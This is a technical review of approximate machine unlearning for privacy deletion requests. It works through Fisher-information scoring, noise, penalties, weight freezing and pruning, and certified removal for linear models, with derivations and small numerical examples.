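# Fisher-information regularisation, weight freezing and pruning in approximate machine unlearning: how they forget and what they do to the retained model

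## What approximate unlearning aims at and what Fisher information measures

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a trained machine learning model. Much of the demand comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask an organisation to erase their data, but a model keeps information from a record even after the organisation deletes the record from its database (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022, *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*). Attackers can sometimes extract that information, so Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*, consider it insufficient to delete only the records. Organisations may also want to remove data that turned out to be wrong or biased.

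A person might ask the operator of a face classifier to remove 100 photographs. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) studied nearly the same case in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*. They trained a small network to tell ten celebrities apart, using at least 400 photographs of each, and then set out to remove 100 photographs of one of them. The forget set is those 100 photographs, and the retain set is all the other training photographs, including the rest of that celebrity's. The retrained model is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

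### Why the retrained model is the standard

Retraining without the forget set satisfies the unlearning request because nothing in the new weights can derive from that data. Training is partly random (the starting weights and the order of the examples vary), so Mercuri and colleagues call unlearning exact when, for every input, the unlearned model's output has the same distribution as the retrained model's.

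Retraining a large model can take weeks and cost millions of dollars, and an operator with many deletion requests would have to do it repeatedly. Some operators cannot retrain at all because they no longer have access to the training data. Approximate unlearning instead alters the existing weights to make the model resemble one retrained without the deleted data. Xu and colleagues distinguish a strong form, which matches the distribution of the retrained model's weights, from a weak form, which matches only its final outputs, so the weights may still contain information about the deleted data. A few approximate methods have a proven bound on the remaining difference, but most methods for deep networks do not, so researchers have to judge them by experiment.

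### Why zero accuracy on the forget set is the wrong target

The retrained model still recognises most of the 100 removed photographs, because it has learned the person's face from the remaining ones. A classifier that gets all 100 wrong therefore does not behave like the retrained model and has not met the request. In the celebrity test, the retrained model misclassified only 15.3% of the removed photographs. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, Golatkar and colleagues found that the retrained model had an error of 19.3% on 100 removed images.

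In class forgetting, the request covers every example of a class, so the retrained model has no examples of that label to learn from and gets all of them wrong. In random forgetting, the forget set is a random sample from all classes. The retrained model has not seen the removed images, so its accuracy on them should equal its accuracy on test images. Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, measured this on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes. Becker and Liebig (2022), in *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested cases between the two by removing growing shares of one digit from a 1,000-image subset of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

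| Study and data | Removed from training | Retrained model's accuracy on the forget set | Its accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golatkar and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 100 images of one class | 80.7% | 85.4% |
| Golatkar and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | one whole class | 0% | 78.9% |
| Becker and Liebig, MNIST | 10% of one class | 100% | 87% |
| Becker and Liebig, MNIST | 50% of one class | 89% | 86% |
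| Becker and Liebig, MNIST | 80% of one class | 57% | 84% |
| Becker and Liebig, MNIST | one whole class | 0% | 80% |
| Mirlach and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | random 1% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| Mirlach and colleagues, Tiny-ImageNet | random 1% | 61.5% | 60.9% |

The right forget accuracy thus depends on the data, the network and the share removed, so the 2025 paper *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* subtracts the forget accuracy of the ideal, retrained model from that of the unlearned model. A large positive difference means the method forgot too little, and a large negative one means it was too aggressive. Only researchers would compute this difference, because it requires the retrained model, and an operator who had that model would not need the unlearned one.

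Overshooting can also reveal which images were forgotten. One simple method assigns random labels to the forgotten images and trains on them. When Golatkar and colleagues plotted the confidence of a model treated this way, its predictions on the forgotten images clustered near chance, unlike the retrained model's. Someone could identify those images by looking for unusually uncertain predictions. The researchers call this a Streisand effect, after the way attempts to suppress information draw attention to it.

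### The Fisher information matrix

To alter a model without spoiling it, one needs to know which weights its predictions depend on. A classifier with weights $w$ assigns to an image $x$ a probability $p_w(y|x)$ for each label $y$. The gradient of $\log p_w(y|x)$ has one entry per weight: the rate at which the log-probability of that label changes as the weight increases. The Fisher information matrix averages the products of these entries over $N$ images and over all labels, giving each label the probability that the model itself assigns to it:

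$$F(w)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{y}p_w(y|x_n)\,\nabla\log p_w(y|x_n)\,\nabla\log p_w(y|x_n)^{\top}$$

Changing the weights by a small vector $\delta$ shifts the model's predictions by about $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}F\delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. The shift is measured in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A large diagonal entry of $F$ means that the predictions are sensitive to the corresponding weight. The off-diagonal entries show how changes to two weights combine to affect the predictions.

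The full Fisher matrix is too large to store. ResNet-18, an image network used in many unlearning studies, has about 11 million weights, so its matrix would have some 120 trillion entries. The diagonal Fisher keeps only the 11 million diagonal entries, one score per weight. It ignores interactions between weights, so two weights may each score high even though changing both together would leave the output unchanged. Golatkar and colleagues found the diagonal too crude for computing a full corrective step towards the retrained weights, but good enough for deciding how much noise to add to each weight.

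The Fisher score depends on the choice of images as much as on the formula. It shows which weights to spare when it is computed on the retain set, and which weights the predictions to be forgotten rely on when it is computed on the forget set.

### One weight, three images

The table below shows the score of a single weight, which multiplies the inputs 1, 2 and −1 in a logistic classifier with two labels. The empirical Fisher is a common shortcut that uses only the label each input has in the data.

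| Image | Probability of the correct label | Gradient, correct label | Gradient, other label | Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.50 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mean | | | | 0.207 | 0.097 |

For image B, the Fisher entry is 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 1.8² = 0.36, while the empirical entry is 0.2² = 0.04. The two versions differ both in scale and in how much each image contributes to the score. Image C, on which the classifier is least certain, contributes 86% of the empirical score but 40% of the Fisher score.

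Some software takes a further shortcut by summing the gradients of a batch before squaring. Here the correct-label gradients sum to −0.29, so the shortcut gives 0.084, whereas squaring each gradient first and then summing gives 0.290. The shortcut's result is smaller because positive and negative gradients cancel, even though each is evidence that the weight matters.

### When the score stands in for curvature

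Much of the theory behind these methods is about the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Near a minimum, it gives the rise in loss caused by a small change in the weights, which is the damage an unlearning method should limit on the retain set. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, shows that the Fisher matrix is what the Hessian would be if the labels came from the model's own predictions instead of the data. For logistic regression, the two matrices are identical. For a deep classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss (the negative log-probability of the correct label), the Hessian has an additional term from the curvature of the network's output. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, bound that term by the size of the remaining prediction errors.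 The term shrinks as the fit improves and vanishes when the fit is perfect, so the Fisher matrix is a reasonable substitute for the Hessian after successful training.

The empirical Fisher has no such justification. Martens gives an example with one weight $\theta$ and the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$, where the Hessian and the Fisher information are both 1 everywhere. The empirical Fisher is $\theta^2$, which is zero at the minimum, where an unlearning method would compute it. In the three-image example, if training continued until every correct label had a probability of 0.99, the Fisher score would be about 0.02 and the empirical score 0.0002.

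Ranking the weights wrongly is more harmful than getting the scale of every score wrong by the same factor, which the user can correct by tuning the strength of the method. The empirical score gives more influence to images the network fits badly, so on a network that has nearly memorised its training set, a few hard or mislabelled images can decide which weights look important. According to Kunstner and colleagues, the empirical and true Fisher matrices agree only if the model can represent the true distribution of the labels and has enough data for its size, conditions that large networks are unlikely to meet. They also suggest drawing one label per image from the model's predictions, which gives an unbiased estimate of the Fisher matrix and takes no more computation than the empirical version.

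The practical effect of this choice is less clear. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared the versions inside elastic weight consolidation, a method that protects old knowledge while a network learns new tasks. On CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, average accuracy was 84.9% with exact computation, 83.8% with sampled labels, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher and 69.5% with no protection. Standard errors were around 0.7 points, and the exact version's advantage was small compared with the gain from using any version. Exact computation on only 500 images per estimate still reached 84.6%. On an easier benchmark, the best accuracies hardly differed, but the batch shortcut needed a penalty strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did. A penalty strength copied from one paper can therefore fail in code that computes the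 score differently, for reasons unrelated to the method.

Papers do not always make this difference clear. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the data's own labels in its formula for what it calls the diagonal Fisher. Becker and Liebig also use the data's labels to approximate the Fisher matrix.

### How studies measure the result

Most studies report accuracy on the retain set, the forget set and test images that were in neither. For class forgetting, all three can look right even when almost nothing has changed inside the network. Golatkar and colleagues included a deliberately shallow baseline that only replaces the forgotten class's row in the final layer. On CIFAR-10 it matched the retrained model almost exactly, with 100% error on the forget set, 0% on the retain set, and 21.0% against 21.1% on test images. Studies also differ in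 how they interpret forget accuracy. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) treats lower forget accuracy as better forgetting, which suits class forgetting but gives better scores to models that forget too much when the forget set is a random sample.

A membership inference attack is an attempt to infer from a model's outputs whether an example was in the training data. Studies often report the probability that the attack ranks a forgotten example above one the model never trained on, so 50% is chance. In tests by Mirlach and colleagues with 1% of the data removed, the retrained model scored about 50% on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. The original model scored 60% on CIFAR-10 and 88% on Tiny-ImageNet, so only about ten points separate the original and retrained models on CIFAR-10. Scores below 50% are no better than scores above it, because an attacker could reverse the ranking.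 AMUN, a method that trains on adversarially altered images, scored 44% on CIFAR-10. Even a score of 50% may only mean that the attack was weak, and Becker and Liebig call a failed attack necessary but not sufficient evidence of forgetting.

Relearning time can reveal traces of the forgotten data that the model's outputs do not show. The experimenter trains the unlearned model on the forgotten data again and counts the passes through the data until the loss falls below a set threshold. If the unlearned model needs far fewer passes than the retrained model, its weights probably still held usable information about that data. The shallow baseline failed this test. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) records forget accuracy after each pass and compares the whole curve with the retrained model's.

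For language models, researchers usually use the term "utility" for performance on material the model was meant to keep. *OFMU* (2025) measures it as accuracy or perplexity (how poorly the model predicts a text) on the retain set or a general benchmark.

Some studies average the gaps to the retrained model across several measures, which can hide a failure to forget. In the CIFAR-10 test with 1% of the data removed, the original model had forgotten nothing, yet its average gap was only 3.9 points because its retain and test accuracy were already close to the retrained model's. Becker and Liebig advise keeping forgetting and retained performance separate, since a method could otherwise improve its score without removing anything.

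### Four things to do to a weight

Once each weight has a score, a method can add noise to the weight, penalise changes to it, freeze it, shrink it or remove it. Fisher forgetting adds random noise to every weight, with less noise where the retain set's score is high. A penalty adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}F_i(w_i-w_i^{*})^2$ to the loss, where $w_i^{*}$ is the weight's trained value and $\lambda$ sets the strength, so moving an important weight away from its trained value raises the loss more. Freezing is the extreme case, in which a mask prevents any change to the weight. Selective synaptic dampening takes weights on which the forget set depends unusually strongly and multiplies them by a factor below one. Pruning sets weights to zero. Penalties and masks only restrict another procedure, such as training on random labels, that does the forgetting. Noise, shrinking and pruning change the weights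 directly, so errors in the score immediately affect predictions on retained data, unless further training repairs the damage.

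## Theory: what a quadratic loss implies for noise, penalties, freezing, shrinking and removal

Adding noise to a weight, penalising its movement, shrinking it and removing it can all harm the model on the data it should keep, and one approximation gives the cost of each. Suppose that the average loss on the retain set, $L_r$, is at a minimum at the trained weights $w^{*}$. The gradient is zero there, so a small change $d$ raises the loss only through its curvature. With the retain set's Fisher matrix $F$ in place of the curvature, this gives

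$$L_r(w^{*}+d)\approx L_r(w^{*})+\tfrac12 d^{\top}Fd$$

With the diagonal Fisher, the quadratic loss is a sum of one term per weight, $\tfrac12F_id_i^2$. Doubling the change $d_i$ quadruples that weight's term. A weight with a hundred times the $F_i$ of another can move only a tenth as far for the same increase in loss.

However, the trained model minimised the loss on all the data, not just the retain set. At its weights, the gradients from the forget and retain sets cancel exactly, so the retain loss still has a slope, which the formula leaves out. This slope is small if the forget set is small or the network fits every example almost perfectly, but it still matters for unlearning because the retrained model lies downhill on the retain loss.

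### What counts as forgetting

Golatkar and colleagues built their theory around an attacker who holds the weights and can compute anything from them. The attacker learns nothing about the forget set if the weights after unlearning have the same distribution as weights that never depended on it. The measure of forgetting is therefore a Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions of weights:

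$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(S(w)\,|\,D)\;\|\;P(S_0(w)\,|\,D_r)\big)$$

Here $D$ is all the training data, $D_r$ is the retain set and $S$ is the unlearning procedure, called scrubbing. $S_0$ is applied to the retrained model, for example to add the same kind of noise, and must not depend on the forget set. Otherwise, $S$ could leave the original model untouched while $S_0$ retrained its model on $D$, and the divergence would be zero although the original model had forgotten nothing.

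The researchers prove that no quantity computed from the weights can have a larger divergence than the weights themselves. A small divergence in the weights therefore also protects the model's outputs and confidences. The divergence, averaged over possible forget sets, limits how much information the attacker can gain about any attribute of the forget set. Both the divergence and the information are measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

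A model with all its weights set to zero would meet this definition perfectly and be useless. The Forgetting Lagrangian adds the loss on the retain set, with a factor $\lambda$ that sets how much forgetting counts:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,[L_r(S(w))]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(S(w)\,|\,D)\;\|\;P(S_0(w)\,|\,D_r)\big)$$

Nobody can calculate the full distribution of a deep network's weights over all random seeds. Golatkar and colleagues get round this by comparing pairs of training runs that share a seed, one on all the data and one on the retain set. The average divergence within such pairs is an upper bound on the divergence in the Lagrangian. If a deterministic correction $h$ moves the trained weights to $h(w)$, the retrained weights are $w'$, and both receive Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$, the divergence for a pair is

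$$\tfrac12\,(h(w)-w')^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(w)-w')$$

A weight that is 0.1 away from its retrained value contributes 0.5 nats when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.125 nats when it has a standard deviation of 0.2. An unlearning method can therefore move the weights closer to the retrained ones, add noise to hide the remaining distance, or do both.

### The exact correction and the Newton step

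For a loss that is exactly quadratic, Golatkar and colleagues derived a correction that turns the trained weights into the retrained ones. They assume gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. Let $A$ be the curvature of the loss on all the data and $B$ the curvature of the loss on the retain set, with both losses now summed over examples. Training on all the data for a time $t$ from starting weights $w_0$ leads to

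$$w=w^{*}+e^{-At}(w_0-w^{*})$$

The correction runs this formula backwards to recover the starting weights, then runs training forwards on the retain loss, whose minimum is $w_r^{*}$:

$$w_0=w^{*}+e^{At}(w-w^{*}),\qquad h(w)=w_r^{*}+e^{-Bt}(w_0-w_r^{*})$$

Both minima follow from the gradients and curvatures at the current weights, so the calculation requires no retraining. (The formula in the paper's main text has one difference the wrong way round, but the proof has it right.)

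After long training, $e^{-Bt}$ vanishes and the starting weights no longer matter. The correction becomes a Newton step, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic function in a single move:

$$h(w)=w-B^{-1}\nabla L_r(w)=w+B^{-1}\nabla L_f(w)$$

The version with the forget loss $L_f$ holds because the two gradients cancel at the minimum of the total loss. An operator who no longer has the retain set can still use this version if they stored the curvature matrix $A$ at the end of training, since the rest can be computed from the forget set.

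A model with one weight illustrates this. Let the retain loss be $2(w-1)^2$ and the forget loss $\tfrac12(w-3)^2$, with curvatures 4 and 1. Training on both gives $w=1.4$, while retraining on the retain loss alone gives $w=1$. At $w=1.4$ the gradient of the retain loss is 1.6, so a Newton step on that loss gives $1.4-1.6/4=1$, the same weight as retraining.

The same step fails if training stopped early. When training starts from zero and stops at $t=0.2$, the original model reaches 0.885 and the retrained model reaches 0.551. The Newton step still moves the original model to 1, which is further from the retrained model than where it started. The time-dependent correction gives 0.551, the same as retraining.

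Golatkar and colleagues tested the time-dependent version on two-dimensional logistic regression. The forget set was one of the two clusters that made up a class. They trained 100 models with different seeds, stopping after 10 passes through the data, before convergence. The correction, with added noise, made the distributions of scrubbed and retrained weights overlap almost perfectly, leaving less than one nat of information. Logistic regression does not have a quadratic loss, so the method worked despite some violation of its assumptions. However, they had to cap the exponential terms, which can grow without limit when real training departs from the idealised flow.

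### How much noise each weight should get

On a real network, $h(w)$ misses the retrained weights by some error, and noise has to hide it. Golatkar and colleagues treat the error as random, with the same variance $\sigma_h^2$ for every weight. If weight $i$ receives noise with variance $s_i$, its share of the Forgetting Lagrangian is

$$\tfrac12F_is_i+\frac{\lambda\sigma_h^2}{2s_i}$$

The first term is the expected rise in the retain loss, and the second is the remaining divergence multiplied by $\lambda$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best variance, $s_i=\sqrt{\lambda}\,\sigma_h F_i^{-1/2}$, so the standard deviation is proportional to $F_i^{-1/4}$.

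The fourth root makes the noise fairly even across weights. If two weights have retain-set scores of 0.04 and 4, a factor of 100 apart, the standard deviations of their noise differ by a factor of only about 3.2. The more sensitive weight gets less noise but still accounts for ten times as much of the expected damage as the other.

Substituting the best variances into the first term and adding up over the network gives an expected rise in the retain loss of

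$$\tfrac12\sum_iF_is_i=\tfrac12\sqrt{\lambda}\,\sigma_h\sum_i\sqrt{F_i}$$

Every weight adds a positive amount to the loss, so at the same noise setting, the loss increases ten times as much in a network with ten times as many weights and a similar spread of scores. With $\sqrt{\lambda}\,\sigma_h=0.01$, a single weight with a score of 0.04 adds only 0.001 to the loss, but a million of them would add 1,000, far beyond the range where the approximation is valid. A large network can therefore tolerate only much weaker noise, which hides less of the distance to the retrained weights.

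The exponent depends on the assumption about the error. Golatkar and colleagues report in their appendix that a power of −1/2 approximated the noise better in experiments than −1/4. The calculation above gives −1/2 if the variance of the error is inversely proportional to $F_i$, which is plausible if training leaves insensitive weights further from their retrained values. The noise on the two example weights would then differ by a factor of 10. Variational forgetting, a second procedure in the paper, minimises the expected retain loss minus $\lambda\log|\Sigma|$ to find the largest noise that doesn't raise the loss too much. For a quadratic loss this gives a variance of $2\lambda/F_i$, so the standard deviation again scales as $F_i^{-1/2}$.

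### A penalty as a substitute for the old loss

The Fisher penalty comes from elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced for networks that learn a task A and then a task B. They start from Bayes' rule, under which the log-probability of the weights given both data sets is

$$\log p(w\,|\,D_A,D_B)=\log p(D_B\,|\,w)+\log p(w\,|\,D_A)+\text{constant}$$

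The last probability contains everything that task A has to say about the weights, but it is far too complicated to store. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian centred on the weights learned for task A, $w_A^{*}$. The narrower the Gaussian is for a weight, the more strongly task A determines that weight, and they set this precision from the diagonal Fisher. The negative logarithm of a Gaussian is a quadratic function, so training on task B then minimises

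$$L_B(w)+\frac{m}{2}\sum_iF_i\,(w_i-w_{A,i}^{*})^2$$

where $m$ is the strength of the penalty ($\lambda$ is already in use for the Forgetting Lagrangian). As Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, explains, the penalty is a local substitute for the loss on task A, so minimising the sum imitates training on both tasks at once. In the derivation $m$ is simply the number of examples in task A, but users tune it because the approximation is imperfect. The derivation also requires nearly perfect predictions on task A.

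Scaling the penalty separately for each weight makes a practical difference. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a sequence of digit-recognition tasks, each with its own fixed shuffling of the pixels. Without a penalty, the network forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on every weight reduced the forgetting but left too little freedom to learn the new tasks. With the Fisher penalty, the network retained the earlier tasks and learned the new ones.

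For unlearning, Bayes' rule works in reverse. Removing the forget set from the posterior means dividing out its likelihood, which turns the objective into the quadratic penalty minus the forget loss. An unlearning method of this kind therefore raises the loss on the forget set while the penalty limits the damage elsewhere. Let $g$ be the gradient of the forget loss at the trained weights. If the method treats the forget loss as a straight line and uses the retain set's scores, it maximises $g_id_i-\tfrac m2F_id_i^2$ for each weight, which gives the step

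$$d_i=\frac{g_i}{mF_i}$$

When $g$ is summed over the forget set and $m$ equals the number of retained examples, this is the Newton step with a diagonal curvature matrix. Increasing $m$ shortens every weight's step by the same factor. If two weights have equal forget gradients, one with a score of 0.04 moves 100 times as far as one with a score of 4. A score close to zero produces a very large step, so implementations usually add a small constant to the scores.

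Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggested adding a separate penalty for each completed task, centred on the weights at that time. Huszár also pointed out that the weights after task B already reflect the penalty for task A, so keeping both penalties counts task A twice and favours the earliest data. He proposed a single penalty centred on the latest weights instead. The same problem would arise in unlearning if an operator added a new penalty for each deletion request, because the older penalties would pull the model back towards its oldest weights, which still reflect the data from the first request.

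### Freezing, shrinking and removing

As $m$ goes to infinity, the step $g_i/(mF_i)$ goes to zero and the weight stays fixed. A mask therefore amounts to a penalty that is infinite for some weights and zero or finite for the others. Under a finite penalty, freeing weight $i$ improves the objective by $g_i^2/(2mF_i)$, which suggests freeing the weights with a large forget gradient and a low score on the retain set. A mask that used only the retain set's scores would free many weights that have no influence on the forget set.

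Shrinking and removal move a weight towards zero, regardless of the direction of the forget gradient. Multiplying a weight by a factor $\beta$ changes it by $-(1-\beta)w_i$ and raises the quadratic loss by $\tfrac12F_i(1-\beta)^2w_i^2$. Removal is the case $\beta=0$, where the increase is $\tfrac12F_iw_i^2$. Optimal brain damage, introduced by LeCun, Denker and Solla in 1990, uses this formula with the curvature in place of $F_i$ to choose which weights to prune. Golatkar and colleagues compare their noise to this method because the noise destroys weights that matter mainly for the forgotten class.

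The table shows each operation applied to two weights, both equal to 0.5. The noise setting is $\sqrt{\lambda}\,\sigma_h=0.01$, and the penalised step uses a forget gradient of 0.01 with $m=1$.

| Operation | Weight with score 0.04 | Weight with score 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.224 | 0.071 |
| Expected rise in retain loss from the noise | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Length of the penalised step | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
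| Rise in retain loss from the step | 0.00125 | 0.0000125 |
| Rise in retain loss from halving the weight | 0.00125 | 0.125 |
| Rise in retain loss from removing the weight | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Removing the sensitive weight increases the loss 100 times as much as removing the insensitive one, but pruning by size alone would rank them equally because they are the same size.

The same formula applies to the forget set if the network fits it well. Shrinking a weight then raises the forget loss by $\tfrac12F_i^{f}(1-\beta)^2w_i^2$, where $F_i^{f}$ is the weight's Fisher score on the forget set. Dividing this by the increase in retain loss gives $F_i^{f}/F_i$, regardless of the weight's size or how strongly it is shrunk. This is a reason to select weights by comparing the two Fisher scores, as selective synaptic dampening does. But the ratio only measures damage to the forget set relative to damage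 to the retain set. It does not account for how the retrained model would behave on the forget examples, so it cannot be used to decide when to stop.

Freezing and removal also make it hard to satisfy a definition of forgetting based on the weights. If a frozen weight differs from its retrained value and receives no noise, the divergence between the two runs is infinite, and an attacker who could repeat the training would see the difference. Pruning avoids this if $S_0$ removes the same weights from the retrained model, but $S_0$ is not allowed to depend on the forget set. If the forget set determines which weights to remove, the pattern of zeros can reveal something about the data. A mask can still help a model match the retrained model's outputs, which is a weaker aim. Pruning also reduces the number of weights that can differ from the retrained model, which is the idea behind an error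 bound for sparse models.

### When weights interact

All these per-weight costs assume that the effects of separate changes simply add up. Suppose that two weights each have a score of 1 and an off-diagonal entry of 0.9:

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The two weights do nearly the same job, so raising one and lowering the other hardly affects the predictions.

| Change to the two weights | True cost | Cost according to the diagonal |
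|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| (1, 1) | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, −0.9) | 0.095 | 0.905 |

The diagonal gives the same increase in loss for the first two changes, although one actually raises the loss 19 times as much as the other. The last two rows show the effect of freezing. If an unlearning method moves the first weight by 1 and a mask holds the second in place, the loss rises by 0.5. If the second weight can compensate by moving −0.9, the loss rises by only 0.095. A mask based on the diagonal can therefore freeze the weights whose movement would have limited the increase in loss.

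The errors are more serious for a Newton step. For a forget gradient of (0.1, −0.1), the correct step is (1, −1), but the diagonal version moves only (0.1, −0.1). If the gradient is (0.1, 0.1), the diagonal version moves each weight by 0.1, nearly twice the correct step of about 0.053. With three weights that all interact this strongly, the step along their shared direction is 2.8 times too long, which leaves the retain loss higher than with no correction. The overshoot is worse in larger groups of interacting weights.

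This is probably why Golatkar and colleagues had to drop the Newton step for deep networks but still used the diagonal for noise. If the noise on each weight is independent, positive and negative interactions between weights cancel on average, so within the quadratic approximation the diagonal entries of $F$ give the expected increase in loss exactly. The full matrix would still allow better noise, with more of it in directions such as (1, −1).

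Without the Newton step, Fisher forgetting adds noise centred on the trained weights. The noise has to cover the distance to the retrained weights, so the method depends on that distance being short. The noise has zero mean, so on average it does not move the model towards the retrained one.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the diagonal Fisher by adding noise to the weights of a network that had learned to play an Atari game. Noise shaped by the inverse of the diagonal reduced the score less than uniform noise did, so the diagonal contains useful information about importance. They then added noise only to weights that had no effect according to the diagonal, and this reduced the score as much as the inverse-Fisher noise had. The pattern was the same whichever game they used. They concluded that the method overstates the certainty that some weights are unimportant. This is a danger for any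 unlearning method that makes its largest changes to weights with low Fisher values.

Other approximations keep some of the interactions between weights. Golatkar and colleagues mention a Kronecker factorisation, which represents each layer's curvature with two smaller matrices. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a property of diffusion models, a type of image generator, to approximate the curvature with its single most important direction.

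### Where the quadratic approximation breaks down

Removal is the operation most likely to leave the region where the quadratic formula holds, because it moves a weight to zero. Consider a logistic classifier with one weight of 4.6 and an input of 1, which gives the correct label a probability of 0.99. The curvature is about 0.01, so the formula predicts that removing the weight will raise the loss by 0.10. The loss actually rises by 0.68, because the curvature increases to 0.25 as the classifier becomes less certain. Including the slope raises the prediction only to 0.15. A network that is very confident about its training data will have low scores throughout, so the formula can greatly underestimate how much large changes raise the loss.

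High confidence is also a problem for the forget gradient. Once a network has memorised the forget set, the loss on those examples, its gradient and the Fisher scores are all close to zero. A Newton step then divides one tiny number by another, and the result may depend mostly on the small constant that the implementation adds for numerical stability. Yet the retrained model may misclassify a fifth of the same examples, so the required change is not small.

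The theory also depends on training being stable, so that removing a few examples does not change the final weights much. Golatkar and colleagues checked this by measuring the retain loss along the straight line from the original to the retrained model. It was convex and almost flat, as the theory requires. But the loss along one line is weak evidence about the other directions in a network with millions of weights, and noise is added in all of them. The researchers had also made stability more likely by starting both models from the same pretrained network and shortening the remaining training. Pretraining greatly improved the bound on the remaining information, but the bound does not cover anything the network learned from the pretraining data.

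A larger forget set weakens the argument further. Golatkar and colleagues held $\lambda$ constant and found that the bound on the remaining information grew as they increased the forget set from one image to a whole class of 404 images. Deleting more data moves the retrained model further from the original, which makes the quadratic approximation less accurate and the distance harder to mask with noise.

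Even when the bound is valid, it may be too weak to protect anyone. For the 100 celebrity photographs, the bound was about 3,300 nats after Fisher forgetting, compared with less than one nat in the logistic regression test. With an upper bound that large, the information could be gone or still be there. The researchers also needed the retrained model to calculate the bound, and they used a single random seed.

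### Guarantees for linear models

Much more can be proved for linear models. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) requires the unlearned and retrained models to be almost indistinguishable. For any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in the set must be within a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ of the probability that retraining does. Having weights close to the retrained ones is not enough, because if a weight would be exactly zero without a certain record, even a tiny remaining value reveals that the record was in the data.

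Their method takes a Newton step, using the full curvature matrix. For least-squares regression the loss really is quadratic, so the step gives exactly the retrained weights and needs no noise. For logistic regression it leaves a small error, visible as a gradient that is not quite zero. Guo and colleagues prove that, when the inputs have a length of at most 1, the size of this remaining gradient after one deletion from $n$ examples is at most

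$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2(n-1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of a term that keeps the weights small. To hide the error, they add a random term to the loss during the original training. The strength of that term sets a budget, and each deletion uses up some of it. When the budget runs out, the operator has to retrain.

The proof requires the loss to have a single minimum, which the term with strength $\alpha$ ensures, and a curvature that does not change too quickly. Weakening that term tenfold raises the bound a hundredfold. The bound also grows with the square of the number of examples deleted in one batch, but only in proportion to their number if the operator deletes them one at a time and recalculates the curvature. In tests on handwritten digits, badly formed digits required the largest corrections because the model relied more on each of them.

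The guarantee lowers the retained model's accuracy. Guo and colleagues measured this on a million photographs of scenes, using a linear classifier trained on features from a network that had learned from other, public images. Ordinary training reached 88.6% accuracy, while a version that could delete more than 10,000 photographs before retraining reached 83.3%. Each deletion took less than 1/250 of the computation of retraining. The guarantee covered only the linear classifier, and the researchers list losses with several minima, which deep networks have, as an unsolved problem.

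The Newton step that failed in deep networks works for logistic regression. *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2021) restored the step to the Fisher method and compared the result with Guo and colleagues' method and a third one on six data sets. The Fisher method came closest overall to the retrained model's accuracy on the deleted data and had good accuracy on test data. It was slower than Guo and colleagues' method, especially on large data sets. The study measured closeness only by accuracy, which is a much weaker test than checking whether the weights are indistinguishable from those of the retrained model.

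Having many weights causes problems even for linear models. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) studies generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, in which the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of examples. Under the paper's definition of certified removal, one Newton step followed by noise was not reliable even for deleting a single example, while two steps were enough. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) also studies Newton-based unlearning with many weights, and still assumes a linear or generalised linear model. Deep networks often have far more weights than training examples and a non-convex loss, so the single-step proofs do not apply to them. That leaves experiments as evidence of unlearning, but Mercuri and colleagues do not accept experiments on their own as a sufficient certificate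 when privacy is at stake.

A result for least squares shows how precise a guarantee can be. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, consider an operator who has the trained model, the forget set and a random sample of $n$ retained examples. Their method raises the loss on the forget set under a quadratic penalty, much like the penalised step above, but with a full curvature matrix estimated from the sample. It does not even need the labels of the retained examples, because the curvature of a squared loss depends only on the inputs. With high probability, the distance between the resulting weights and the true best weights for the retained data is at most a constant times

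$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{N_r}}+\omega\Delta\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}$$

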